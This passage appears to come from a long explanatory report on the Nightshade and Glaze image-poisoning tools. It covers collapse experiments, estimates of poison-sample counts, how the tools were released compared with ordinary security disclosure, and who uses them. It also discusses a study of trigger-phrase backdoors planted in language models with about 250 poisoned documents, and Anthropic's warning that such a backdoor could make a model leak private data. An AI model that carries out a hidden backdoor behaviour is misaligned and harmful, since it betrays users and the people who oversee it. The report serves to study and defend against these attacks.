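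Citing other researchers' work, Ding and colleagues called FID ineffective for judging the visual quality of generated images, and they used two other tests to study the collapse in more detail. The simpler test counts a picture as accurate if its CLIP score, which measures how well it fits its prompt, is higher than those of the worst-fitting tenth of an unpoisoned model's pictures. An unpoisoned model therefore scores about 90% by construction. The researchers updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 pairs, including only 40 poison samples for each targeted word, and asked it for pictures of 1,000 common things. The table gives the share of accurate pictures for Nightshade's poison and for plain wrong captions.

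| Words poisoned | Poison as share of the update | Accurate with Nightshade | Accurate with wrong captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 72.6% | 65.4% |
| 250 | 20% | 62.0% | 43.3% |
| 500 | 40% | 56.6% | 35.7% |

The model did about as badly on words that had no poison samples as on those that did. With 500 poisoned words, its accuracy on unpoisoned words was 54.8%. It produced incoherent images when asked for a seashell or a balloon, and the cross-attention maps for those words looked like scattered noise. For a prompt such as "a photo of dog wearing hat", the maps for "dog" and "hat" became almost indistinguishable.

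A second measure therefore also showed the collapse, but Nightshade caused it more slowly than wrong captions did. Nightshade's advantage over that simpler attack when targeting a single word did not carry over to this test. Its samples are still harder for a developer to find by comparing pictures with captions. Damage also varied between models. With wrong captions for 250 words, SDXL fell to 51.9% accuracy, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 stayed at 81.4%. But many of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were a single block of colour, so the accuracy score alone did not show the full damage.

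### Why unpoisoned words fail too

Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by treating training as the alignment of two maps, one of words and one of pictures. On the first, "dog" lies near "puppy". On the second, photos of dogs lie near photos of puppies. The model has to learn which place on the picture map belongs to each place on the word map, and the training pairs are its guide. The researchers measured how hard a set of pairs makes this task with a quantity they call alignment difficulty:

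AD = w · mean D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − w) · mean |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its caption, and D is the distance between the features of two items. The first average is large when captions fit their own pictures badly. The second covers every combination of two pairs i and k, and it is large when similar captions go with dissimilar pictures or dissimilar captions go with similar pictures. The weight w was 0.8 in the experiments.

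Poison for one word makes up so little of the data that it hardly changes either average. The model can learn "dogs look like cats" about as easily as it learned what dogs really look like, and its other associations stay the same. With hundreds of poisoned words, the associations it has to learn start to conflict. "Dog" has to lead to cats in the poisoned pairs and to dogs in the clean ones, "cat" may have to lead to hats, and "puppy" lies close to "dog" on the word map. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot fit all of these associations learns a weighted average of them. The average of a cat, a hat and a chandelier is a point on the picture map with no recognisable picture.

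The researchers proved only part of this. Their theorem shows that if clean examples of different concepts are neatly separated, there is a set of poison samples for which difficulty grows with the number of poisoned words. They conjectured that a model collapses above some level of difficulty, but could not say where that level lies.

The measurements agree with the theory within each kind of poison, but less well across the two kinds. Nightshade samples for 500 words raised the difficulty only from 0.441 to 0.465, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. Wrong captions for 100 words gave a slightly higher difficulty, 0.470, yet accuracy was higher, at 65.4%. One probable reason is that the researchers calculated difficulty with CLIP's features, whereas Nightshade's perturbation is designed to change the features produced by the generator's encoder. CLIP's features for a poisoned image of a dog are still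 close to those for a normal one, so the formula misses part of the mismatch between image and caption in the generator's training.

Tests on two smaller image collections give limited support. Poisoning did not cause a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has just ten kinds of object, to collapse, probably because ten associations are easy to learn even when some are false. With ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds, the researchers updated a model on pictures of 100 kinds and saw collapse once they had poisoned more than 50 of them, when over half of the pictures in the update had a wrong label. Accuracy on untouched kinds dropped to 19% when every label in the update was wrong.

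A collapsed model recovers slowly. Ding and colleagues trained their worst Nightshade-poisoned model on another 30,000 clean pairs, and accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, with most of the gain coming from the first 10,000. They concluded that the developer would do better to go back to a copy saved before the poisoning. A developer who keeps such copies therefore loses only the update and the time spent on it.

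### From 50 samples to a full-scale training run

Reports that 50 or 100 pictures can corrupt SDXL are accurate about the experiment, but it mixed the poison into an update of 100,000 image-caption pairs, after SDXL's developers had already trained the model on hundreds of millions. If the update was a random sample of LAION-Aesthetic, the Nightshade paper's figures imply that about 50 of its pairs (0.049%) mention a dragon, or about 100 counting related words. So 100 poison samples for "dragon" would at least match the number of clean dragon pictures in the update, and 50 would be at least half as many.

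This makes the result less surprising, but it still matters. Before the update, SDXL had learned about dragons from perhaps hundreds of thousands of pictures, and a hundred poisoned ones were enough to override that. Developers who make small updates with freshly scraped pictures should take the result seriously. Larger updates also bring in more clean pictures of dragons, which could offset the poisoned ones.

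Later experiments from the laboratory suggest that the proportion of poisoned samples in the training data matters more than their number. In the original study, poisoning with wrong captions took up to 1,000 samples to work. When Wu and colleagues used wrong captions on SDXL, 125 samples per word gave a success rate of 93%, but they updated the model on only 12,500 image-caption pairs. In both studies, the samples for one word made up about 1% of the data. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues poisoned 25 words at once and measured success differently.

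The collapse result needs the same adjustment. Poisoning 250 words with 100 samples each takes 25,000 poisoned pictures, and these were mixed with about 100,000 clean ones, so 20% of the pictures were poisoned. Older attacks typically needed that same share, which Nightshade avoids when it attacks a single word. Even in the mildest test in the follow-up study, with 100 poisoned words, 8% of the pictures were poisoned.

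The model trained from scratch is the fairer test of a large training run, because clean pictures of the concept outnumbered the poison in its data. If its million captions mentioned dragons as often as LAION-Aesthetic does, they would include some 500 to 1,000 relevant pictures, several times the number of poison samples. Shan, Ding and colleagues used this model to test how much more poison an attack needs as the clean data grows, and found a roughly linear relationship. For an attack to succeed 90% of the time, the number of poison samples had to equal about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept.

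For a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, the 2% rule gives an estimate of about 12,500 poison pictures, or 2% of the dataset's 624,000 dragon-related pairs. All of them would be captioned as dragons and point to the same wrong concept. The laboratory's own papers give different sizes for the dataset. Ding and colleagues put it at 120 million pairs, perhaps because they used a stricter selection, and at that size the estimate falls to about 2,500.

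Either way, the rule goes well beyond the evidence. Shan's dissertation shows that the linear relationship comes only from the small model trained from scratch, so applying it to LAION-Aesthetic assumes that it holds over a several-hundredfold increase in data. The rule also poorly predicts what happens when a trained model is updated. For a 100,000-pair update with 100 dragon-related pictures, it would require two poison samples, yet 50 samples failed in a fifth or more of the tests. A trained model has already learned what a dragon is, so the poison has to overcome that knowledge as well as the new clean pictures.

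Estimates for a large update therefore vary widely. Ten million new pairs would contain about 10,400 dragon-related pictures. The 2% rule gives an estimate of around 200 poison samples, while the ratio in the SDXL tests, one poison sample for every two clean pictures, implies about 5,000.

Experiments on language models show that the amount of poison needed does not always grow with the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes training models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce garbled text after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Nightshade probably differs because each additional correctly labelled picture of a dog counteracts its poison, whereas additional clean text hardly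 ever contains the trigger phrase and so does not weaken the association the poison taught.

Attacks with narrow targets can also need few poisoned images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes training a CLIP-type model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025% of the total. The researchers chose images hosted on web domains that anyone could buy for a total of $1,000, and replaced them only in their own copy of the dataset. The poison made the model misclassify one chosen picture in 60% of cases. This was a full-sized training run, which Nightshade has not been tested in, but changing how a model labels one picture is a much smaller task than changing what it thinks a common noun means.

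By the same reasoning, Nightshade should work best on uncommon words. If a full-scale training set has only 5,000 pictures related to a subject, the 2% rule would require 100 poisoned samples, which one busy illustrator could supply. A rare monster or a minor style of illustration would therefore be a far easier target than "dog". Poisoning such words would also do less damage, since few people type them.

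The amount of poison needed for a full collapse is harder to estimate, because nobody knows whether it depends on the number of poisoned words or on the share of poison in the data. If each word needed only what the 2% rule requires, 250 words as common as "dragon" would take about 3 million poison pictures. If the share has to match the SDXL test, with one poison picture for every four clean ones, a base model trained on 600 million clean pairs would take 150 million. Researchers haven't settled the question because training models takes so much computing time. Wu and colleagues trained only one model from scratch, on about 500,000 pairs, and explained that even the smallest of their models took ten days to train on a powerful graphics processor.

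## How the tools were released, and how that differs from ordinary security disclosure

Security researchers routinely attack other people's systems and publish what they find, as the Chicago group did with the Nightshade paper. The group departed from usual practice by also turning the attack into a free program that artists could run at home, without waiting for the companies concerned to protect their models.

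### The usual order of events

Coordinated disclosure means telling a system's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a repair before telling everyone else. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and manufacturers handle such reports, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router accepts any password that contains a certain character. She reports this to the manufacturer, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if she needs one. The manufacturer's engineers confirm the flaw and decide how urgent it is compared with their other reports. Then they write and test a fix, ideally a software patch. The public learns about the flaw and the fix together, and then the patch has to be installed on the routers in people's homes.

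This order protects the people who own the routers. If the researcher published first, anyone could break in and the owners could do little about it. Researchers and manufacturers often disagree over timing, and many researchers set a deadline after which they will publish regardless, to press slow companies to write the patch. The major security conferences make responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities a condition of peer review.

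### How Glaze and Nightshade came out

Glaze raised few questions of this kind, because it changes what a mimic's fine-tuned model learns about one artist, and a mimic is not a manufacturer who might issue a patch. The team posted its paper in February 2023, released the beta in March and presented the work at USENIX Security in August. In its slides for the talk, the team showed someone's attempt to bypass the cloak on a painting by Karla Ortiz, and promised to keep testing such attacks and updating the program (Glaze Project, 2023). By then the team had the duties of a software maker. The Zurich researchers whose removal method led to version 2.1 told the team about the method before publishing.

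Nightshade attacks base models, whose makers could act on a report. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues say they told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publication. They do not list Midjourney or Runway, which artists were suing at the time.

The team posted the preprint in October 2023 and gave one magazine, MIT Technology Review, an early look. For its article *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, a reporter asked the same four companies how they might respond, and none replied. The team released the app on 18 January 2024 and presented the paper in San Francisco that May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field.

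| Phase | Ordinary disclosure | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds a flaw | The laboratory finds that a few pictures can corrupt a word |
| Reporting | She tells the manufacturer | The team tells four companies |
| Validation | The manufacturer confirms the flaw and ranks its urgency | The companies do not answer a reporter's questions |
| Remediation | The manufacturer prepares a patch | The team seeks none |
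| Public awareness | The public learns of the flaw and the patch together | The public learns of the attack in October 2023, with no patch |
| Deployment | Owners install the patch | Artists install the attack, from January 2024 |

The Nightshade app came out about three months after the preprint. The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) thanks artists for their patience and explains that the developers had been busy turning Nightshade into something artists could use. The gap was also about as long as many researchers give a manufacturer before they publish a security flaw. Companies had the algorithm in October, so they could have started testing filters before any artist was able to run the program.

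### Why the team did not want a fix

Zhao sometimes described Nightshade much as any researcher would describe a vulnerability. "Nightshade shows that these models are vulnerable and there are ways to attack," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in ETCentric's *AI Poison Pill App Nightshade Has 250K Downloads in 5 Days*. Researchers who disclose a vulnerability normally ask for it to be fixed. But according to VentureBeat, the Nightshade developers wrote in the app's announcement that their goal, rather than to break models, was to raise "the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing became a realistic alternative.

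The idea is that each picture scraped without permission should place a small burden on the developer, who must either check it for poison or accept some risk of a damaged model. An easy, reliable patch would remove almost all of that burden, and artists would lose the bargaining power it gives them. Zhao told Document Journal in *The tool sabotages machine learning models from the inside* (2023) that "AI companies hold all the cards", and that he wanted to shift some of the power to artists.

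The team's intended remedy was for developers to license the pictures they train on, which would deal with Nightshade and any later version of it. But licensing requires a company to change how it does business, which an engineer can't do with a software update.

Publicity also helps the tools work as a deterrent, since they can deter only people who have heard of them. By contrast, the owner of a faulty router is safer while few people know about the fault. If artists had poisoned their pictures in secret, they might have spoiled a model, but they would not have persuaded anyone to pay for a licence. The notice to the four companies gave them time to prepare, as in ordinary disclosure, but it also delivered the threat.

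Nobody had shown the attack working in a full-scale training run, so a company could decide that the added cost was too small to worry about.

### Published methods, private code

The two papers give the formulas, perturbation budgets and test details, which is enough for a competent researcher to write a version of either program. But the Glaze Project withheld Glaze's code "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations* mistakenly called the program open source.

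The secrecy made independent testing harder. Hönig and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared Glaze with two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which they could run from the original code. Glaze's code was not public and its developers were unable to share it, so the Zurich team had to run pictures through the Windows program and work with the output. The Glaze developers did share the script they had used for fine-tuning in their own tests, which let the team trace the weaker protection in its early results to small differences in software and settings.

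Keeping the code private doesn't stop a determined attacker for long. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an opponent will learn how a system works, and try to design systems that stay secure anyway. Anyone who has Glaze or Nightshade can also run thousands of pictures through it and compare the results with the originals, which is how *LightShed*, a later removal method, learns what the changes look like.

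The team at first planned the opposite for Nightshade. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2023 that the developers were making it open source so that other people could build their own versions. Zhao argued that the tool would become more powerful as more people made versions of it. That is plausible, since a company would probably find it harder to filter out images made by dozens of variants than by a single program.

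Zhao had wanted to encourage people to tinker with Nightshade, but the download page offers finished programs for Windows and Mac, not source code. Users must also accept a licence that rules out such tinkering. According to VentureBeat, it lets them run Nightshade only on machines they control and forbids them to modify its code or copy, distribute or resell it for commercial purposes. The argument for keeping Glaze's code private, that open code helps attackers, applies equally to Nightshade.

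The team also dropped, or at least postponed, a plan to build Nightshade into Glaze as an option. When Nightshade was released, the team was still testing how the two tools' perturbations interact in the same picture. It told artists who wanted to use both to run Nightshade first and then Glaze, and warned them that the changes might be more visible. It also told artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone.

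The software does not check whose pictures a user is treating. VentureBeat pointed out that someone could run Nightshade on another person's art or on AI-generated pictures. But the team limits WebGlaze, which runs on servers it pays for, to invited artists, and it invites only those who do not use generative AI tools.

### What the team tells users

Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains how to tag a picture. After the artist selects one, the program guesses its main subject and fills in a one-word tag, which she can correct. A photo of a girl in a forest should be tagged "girl", or "supergirl" if the girl is Supergirl. The artist should then put the same word in the alt text, the caption or elsewhere near the picture, so that a scraper collects the two together.

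The program is meant to make the same kind of change for everyone who uses a given tag, for example turning all cars into cows, so thousands of artists who have never met can push a word towards the same wrong meaning.

Like Glaze, Nightshade has settings for strength and search time. The developers suggest a lower strength for artists who dislike visible changes, and they warn that a 20-minute job can take five hours on a computer busy with other programs.

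The Nightshade team also recommends not labelling treated pictures as "Nightshaded" in posts or online galleries, because companies that train models could then easily find them and filter them out. An artist who only wants to stay out of the training data might welcome being filtered out, so the advice makes sense only if some poisoned pictures are meant to reach that data. This fits awkwardly with the team's statement that it does not aim to break models, although poison that companies could avoid by reading a label would not deter them.

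So the four companies learned about the method but not which files it had altered. In ordinary disclosure, a researcher gives the manufacturer whatever it needs to find the flaw in its product.

### How institutions received the tools

Besides the distinguished paper award, Glaze won the 2023 USENIX Internet Defense Prize, a Chicago Innovation Award and a special mention in TIME magazine's best inventions of the year, according to the Glaze Project. MIT Technology Review named Shan its 2024 Innovator of the Year. Shan and colleagues acknowledge funding for Nightshade from the US National Science Foundation and from GARD, a programme run by the military research agency DARPA to make AI systems harder to deceive.

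These honours are weaker evidence of support for offensive tools than they appear. The 2023 prizes were for Glaze, which does not affect the base model, and were awarded before the team released the Nightshade app. VentureBeat likewise called Glaze defensive and Nightshade "an offensive tool". The best evidence that the field accepted Nightshade is that a leading conference published the paper when the app was already in use.

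Ethics review is even weaker evidence. A university review board approved the study in which people judged pictures from poisoned models, but such boards exist to protect research participants, in this case the raters. They do not normally consider how a program run by thousands of strangers might affect an image generator's users. Hönig and colleagues' own board also approved a user study that showed how to defeat Glaze, so such approval can't settle which side should have released its work.

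Conferences look more directly at the harm a paper could do. The IEEE symposium has had a research ethics committee since 2022 and encourages authors to consult the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Its reviewers also see new attacks every year. The Nightshade team had tested its new attack in experiments and notified several of the affected companies. A rule that researchers must notify a company doesn't necessarily require them to hope the company will fix the flaw.

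*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that every paper submitted to USENIX Security 2026 must now include an ethics analysis based on stakeholders, meaning everyone the work could affect. It lists disclosing tools and methods that malicious people could use as one way research can cause harm. Under this rule, the Nightshade team would have had to consider people who neither made the art nor scraped it, such as a teacher who asks for a picture of a car and gets a cow. The team could have weighed this harm against the artists' losses in the same analysis, so the paper might well have been accepted anyway.

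The attack was probably easier to accept because it mainly targeted large companies, its users were individual artists, and the damage was limited to incorrect images. A free program that let patients poison a model for reading X-rays would probably have met much more resistance, even if its developers had notified every manufacturer.

### A poisoning study published for defenders

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the 250-document study of language models. Its attack is a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Two of the researchers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the Zurich study of Glaze.

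The researchers had no complete fix either. Their tests suggested that further training on clean text might eventually remove a backdoor in some settings, and they called for more research on defences. Anthropic acknowledged that the results might encourage people to try such attacks, but judged the benefits to be greater, mainly because a public warning should help defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards.

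Anthropic also argued that the number 250 was of little use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting text they control into a company's training data at all. An attacker who was sure of placing one web page there could just make the page longer. UK AISI, the government institute, explained its motives more briefly in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, saying that it wanted to raise awareness and get others to protect their models.

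*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* says in its ethics statement that the researchers were not releasing code or data that could help an attacker, and that others had already described the attacks they used. The researchers had also not shown that a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. The Glaze team kept its code private too, but its aim was to stop people from defeating the program.

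Anthropic's point about timing suggests that artists are at a disadvantage. Once somebody has downloaded a treated picture, the artist can't change the perturbation in that copy, but a developer can take years to find a way of detecting or removing it. Hönig and colleagues made this argument against Glaze. If it is right, the Nightshade paper and app will help developers more than artists in the long run, because developers can learn from them what to look for. The release could still benefit artists if companies start buying licences before they have a good filter, or if filtering at full scale remains expensive.

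Each group's reasons also match its position. Anthropic sells models trained on public text, so it gains if the whole industry learns to resist poisoning. The Chicago researchers have no product to sell, but they built their tools with artists and openly took the artists' side.

The possible harm also differs, which may explain some of the caution over the language model study. Gibberish after a rare phrase is fairly harmless, but Anthropic warned that someone could use a backdoor to make a model leak private data, and users would see nothing wrong until the trigger appeared. Nightshade's effects appear in ordinary use, as soon as someone types the poisoned word.

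The 250-document study was meant to encourage defenses against poisoned training text, so an inexpensive way to remove the poison would serve its purpose, whereas an inexpensive filter for Nightshade would lead the Chicago team to start work on a new version.

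## Who uses the tools, and how much poisoned art can reach a training set

Nightshade can change a base model only if many artists run it and post the results online. Download counts are the usual evidence that they do. The table combines totals from conference slides by Shan and colleagues, VentureBeat, Chicago magazine, and Paradowski's *Light in the darkness* (2025), a university notice about LightShed.

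| Date | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1 million | Not yet released |
| January 2024 | 2.2 million | 250,000 in five days |
| March 2025 | Over 5 million | Over 2 million |
| June 2025 | Over 8.8 million for both together | |

So many people tried to download Nightshade at once in its first week that the team had to put copies on other servers. Combined downloads of the two tools grew by less than 2 million in the spring of 2025. Paradowski notes that interest in the tools revived that March, when ChatGPT users began generating pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The June figure appears to be the latest public total. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of online conflict over generative AI, still quoted the 250,000 downloads from Nightshade's first five days.

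### From downloads to users

The published download totals do not separate updates from first installations, so they do not show how many people use the tools. Someone who installed the Glaze beta and then versions 1.0, 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 may account for six downloads, or twelve with a second computer.

The team can't see what people do with Glaze either. The program works offline and sends no pictures back, according to the Glaze Project. It contacts the university only to check for updates. Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had not looked up where Nightshade's downloads came from, but judged from social media that they came from all over the world.

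Some downloads probably never led to a treated picture. Soon after Glaze came out, someone anonymously added it to a user-reported list of viruses, and security software then flagged it as malware whenever people downloaded it. Chicago magazine reported that Zhao blamed "tech bros", but nobody knows who did it.

WebGlaze, the browser version, gives a better idea of how many people use Glaze than downloads do, because each account belongs to an invited artist. Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* reports over 1.3 million downloads of Glaze but only "thousands of artists" on WebGlaze. The people who download Glaze and those who use WebGlaze overlap only partly, so these figures don't show what share of downloads lead to regular use.

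Surveys of artists suggest heavy use in some circles. Of the 203 artists in the robots.txt survey by Liu and colleagues, 169 had done something to protect themselves from AI, and 71% of those used Glaze, which is about 120 people, or 59% of the sample. The researchers found participants through artists' professional networks, and two of the researchers had built Glaze, so the share among artists in general is almost certainly lower. Artists mentioned Nightshade only as one of several alternatives.

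Reddit users also seem to prefer the defensive tool. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities, and looked for actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mostly through image cloaking, the category for tools like Glaze. Data poisoning made up 4.6%.

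Even researchers who study artists' resistance to AI have little data on who uses Glaze and Nightshade. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals whose careers they had verified. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI and 88% never used image generators in their work, so they are the kind of artists the Chicago team built its tools for. But the researchers concluded that artists' use and acceptance of the tools "remain understudied".

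### One picture's route to a training run

Glaze can work when just one person, the mimic, picks out an artist's pictures by hand and downloads them. Nightshade depends on automated collection on a huge scale. If an illustrator treats a painting of a dragon to help poison the word "dragon", the picture can be dropped at many points before it reaches a training set.

She first has to run the program, which works only on Windows and Mac computers. To run it on a graphics card under Windows, she needs an Nvidia card with more than 4 gigabytes of memory, and a few older models cause problems. The Glaze Project had expected users to have desktop computers, but learned after releasing Glaze that many worked on phones, tablets or old machines. Those artists can use WebGlaze, but it runs only Glaze, so they still can't poison a picture.

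On a computer without a suitable graphics card, treating one picture may take 20 minutes, so an artist with 200 older pictures would have to leave her computer running for almost three days. An illustrator quoted by CG Channel treated a picture with Glaze 2.0 in under two minutes on an Nvidia GTX 1070. At that speed, 200 pictures would take less than seven hours. *GLEAN* (2024), a study of how to remove Glaze, estimates that glazing a dataset of larger WikiArt images would take four to seven months even on one powerful card.

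If the illustrator then sees an odd texture in the dragon's sky, she can lower the intensity, which also weakens the poison, or post the original. Using Glaze as well takes longer and leaves more visible marks. Zhao told VentureBeat in January 2024 that artists were running both programs anyway, and that a combined version would take at least another month. In March 2025, Chicago magazine described the combined version as still in development.

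A website may shrink and compress a painting when an artist uploads it. The Glaze Project maintains that cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots don't break Glaze. But in its Nightshade guide, it advises artists to do any resizing or watermarking before they treat a picture, to get the most out of the tools, which suggests that later changes make them somewhat less effective. An artist can follow that advice for her own edits, but the website makes its changes after she has treated the picture.

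Developers also shrink pictures. *LAION-5B* (2022) lists the training stages of an early Stable Diffusion model. The first was 237,000 steps, or small adjustments to the model, on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and later stages used 512 by 512. If the dragon painting is 2,048 pixels square, the first stage reduces it to an eighth of its width, so each remaining pixel replaces 64 original ones. Very fine changes would largely average out. The Glaze Project gives no figures for a reduction of that size to support its assurance about resizing.

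Nightshade can affect a model only if a crawler finds the poisoned image, and artists' other defences make that less likely. Liu and colleagues found that the portfolio hosts ArtStation and Carbonmade present automated visitors with a challenge much like a captcha. Carbonmade also tells Common Crawl's crawler to stay away, and it does. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang and colleagues. Successfully blocking a crawler keeps poisoned images from reaching the training set through it, and artists who respond to AI by posting less work leave fewer poisoned images to collect.

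The crawler also has to collect text that describes the picture. In a dataset built like LAION-5B, that text comes from the alt text. If the illustrator leaves it empty, the painting never becomes an image-text pair, and if she enters only a title, the model may not connect the picture with dragons. Karla Ortiz, for example, named the first glazed painting ever posted *Musa Victoriosa*, a title few people would type into an image generator. A developer who writes new captions for scraped pictures would remove this obstacle to poisoning by supplying the missing description.

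Developers then discard most of the images they have collected. LAION selected the images in LAION-Aesthetic with a model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. This subset holds about 10% or 2% of LAION-5B, depending on which of the Chicago laboratory's two estimates is right. A polished fantasy painting is probably more likely to be selected than the average web image. Small copies, which many artists now upload on purpose, may be less likely to be used, because another stage of Stable Diffusion's training used a high-resolution subset.

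Nightshade works only if enough people poison pictures associated with the same word, and artists using it may not draw the same things. Shan and colleagues imagine large companies dividing up the work, with Disney treating its pictures of Cinderella and coordinating with others on "mermaid". Freelance illustrators have less choice of subject because they draw what their clients order.

A rough calculation with guessed inputs shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose artists post a million pictures treated with Nightshade, and 1% of them show dragons, about ten times the share in LAION-Aesthetic. If crawlers collect a third of those 10,000 dragons with usable text and the developer keeps a tenth of what they collect, about 330 reach the training run. Poisoning a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take an estimated 12,500.

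Shan and colleagues expected such losses. They argue that Nightshade needs so few samples that artists who upload them widely can succeed even if developers crawl and use only a small portion. A set of 330 pictures might well be enough for a small update, or for a word much rarer than "dragon". Poisoning a common word in a full training run would require far smaller losses or far more artists.

### No count of treated pictures

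Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many pictures in any public dataset were treated with Glaze or Nightshade. LAION-5B, the collection researchers have examined most closely, came out in 2022, before either tool existed. It consists of links, so an artist who replaced the file at an old address with a treated one could still affect later downloads, but no one seems to have counted such replacements. Developers have also become cautious about disclosing their training data, as *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out, so it is hard to tell how much newer generators still rely on LAION's data.

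Treated pictures carry no label, so a researcher who wanted to count them would have to detect the perturbation. This may be feasible, since Paradowski reports that LightShed identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy in tests. But if LightShed made the same proportion of errors on ordinary pictures, it would wrongly flag 200,000 in a collection of one billion. The collection might contain fewer treated pictures than that, so the researcher would need a second way to check.

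Poisoned text is easier to trace than treated pictures, which are scattered across thousands of portfolios and social media accounts. Zhang and colleagues could search public archives for poisoned text because people had revealed on Reddit the web addresses that served it.

### WebGlaze, art platforms and companies

Artists leave work untreated mostly because of the hardware and time the tools require. The Glaze team has tried to reduce these obstacles since August 2023 with WebGlaze, which lets artists upload a picture from any device with a browser. A server at the university applies Glaze, emails the artist the result and deletes both copies. The service ran on Amazon's cloud until the team's free credits ran out, and it now runs on a machine in the basement of the computer science building. Each user has a daily and a weekly limit.

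The team hands out some of its invitations at conventions. In October 2025 Zhao took about 500 to Lightbox Expo, an event for illustrators and animators, according to posts by The Glaze Project. Research grants pay for the work, and in 2024 middle school pupils in Washington held a bake sale to help fund it.

Glaze and Nightshade could reach far more people if art platforms applied them to every picture on upload. Shan and colleagues said in 2023 that they were working on integration with platforms. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) suggest much the same in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, and compare it to how social media sites already remove location data from photographs. But they doubt that commercial sites will put users' interests ahead of their own income, since Reddit and Tumblr have sold users' data to AI developers. A site that hopes to license its pictures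 for training also has a financial reason not to make them less useful for it.

Processing every upload would also take a lot of hardware. The 2023 version of Glaze took 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card, so a site with 100,000 uploads a day would need 83 such cards running around the clock. Later versions are faster, so it would now need fewer.

Keeping crawlers out, as ArtStation tries to do with its challenges, is easier for a platform than treating all its pictures with Nightshade. Some of the artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues had left Instagram for Cara, a portfolio site, for better protection from AI crawlers. If a platform did treat all its pictures, developers would soon learn to avoid it. Shan and colleagues would count that as a kind of success, because a company that detects the poison and skips the picture is no longer training on it.

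Shan and colleagues write that since releasing Nightshade, they have begun talks with several companies in different creative industries that want to use it on their copyrighted material. Chicago magazine also reported that entertainment companies had approached their laboratory. Neither account names a company or describes a finished deployment.

A film studio would avoid several of the losses that affect an individual artist. It has the hardware, it can write consistent captions for thousands of pictures, and it may own a large share of the good images of a character. It would still have to contend with untreated stills from reviewers and drawings by fans.

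### Why artists use the tools or do without them

Kim Van Deun, whose email first put the laboratory in touch with artists, uses Nightshade when she posts her work. She told Chicago magazine that she expects it to have more impact than Glaze. For others, the value seems partly emotional. In their slides, Shan and colleagues mention thousands of thank-you emails and describe Glaze as a boost to morale.

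Artists may adopt a measure even if they doubt it works. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 47% of the artists had adopted robots.txt or wanted to, despite widespread doubt that AI companies would obey it. Five artists thought tools that block crawlers might help them legally, for example as evidence in a court case.

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, some of whom make fan art or fan fiction, and found that they responded very differently to the worry that AI would be trained on their work. One had stopped posting visual art online and now shares it only in person. Another had seen fan fiction writers put requests not to train AI at the top of their stories, but did not think these would stop anybody. A third, who enjoys glitch art, was excited about data poisoning because he hoped corrupted datasets would make image generators produce something stranger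 and less predictable.

Less is known about people who stop using the tools. Slow processing, unsuitable hardware and visible marks are the obvious reasons, but fear of being falsely accused of using AI may be another. Several artists told Jiang and colleagues that they had this fear, and one now records most of her working process as proof. Viewers who suspect AI look for oddities in a picture, so an unexplained texture from Glaze could plausibly make a hand-painted work look more suspicious.

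Professional illustrators may not control whether their published work is treated with Glaze or Nightshade. A client who owns a picture, as Disney owned some of Hollie Mengert's, decides which version to publish, and the artist can treat only the copy in her own portfolio.

The people who take action against AI are apparently not the angriest ones. Zhang and colleagues found that, within the same Reddit community, users who posted about such actions were less likely than other users to post toxic content, meaning posts rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion.

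### Other tools for pictures, video and sound

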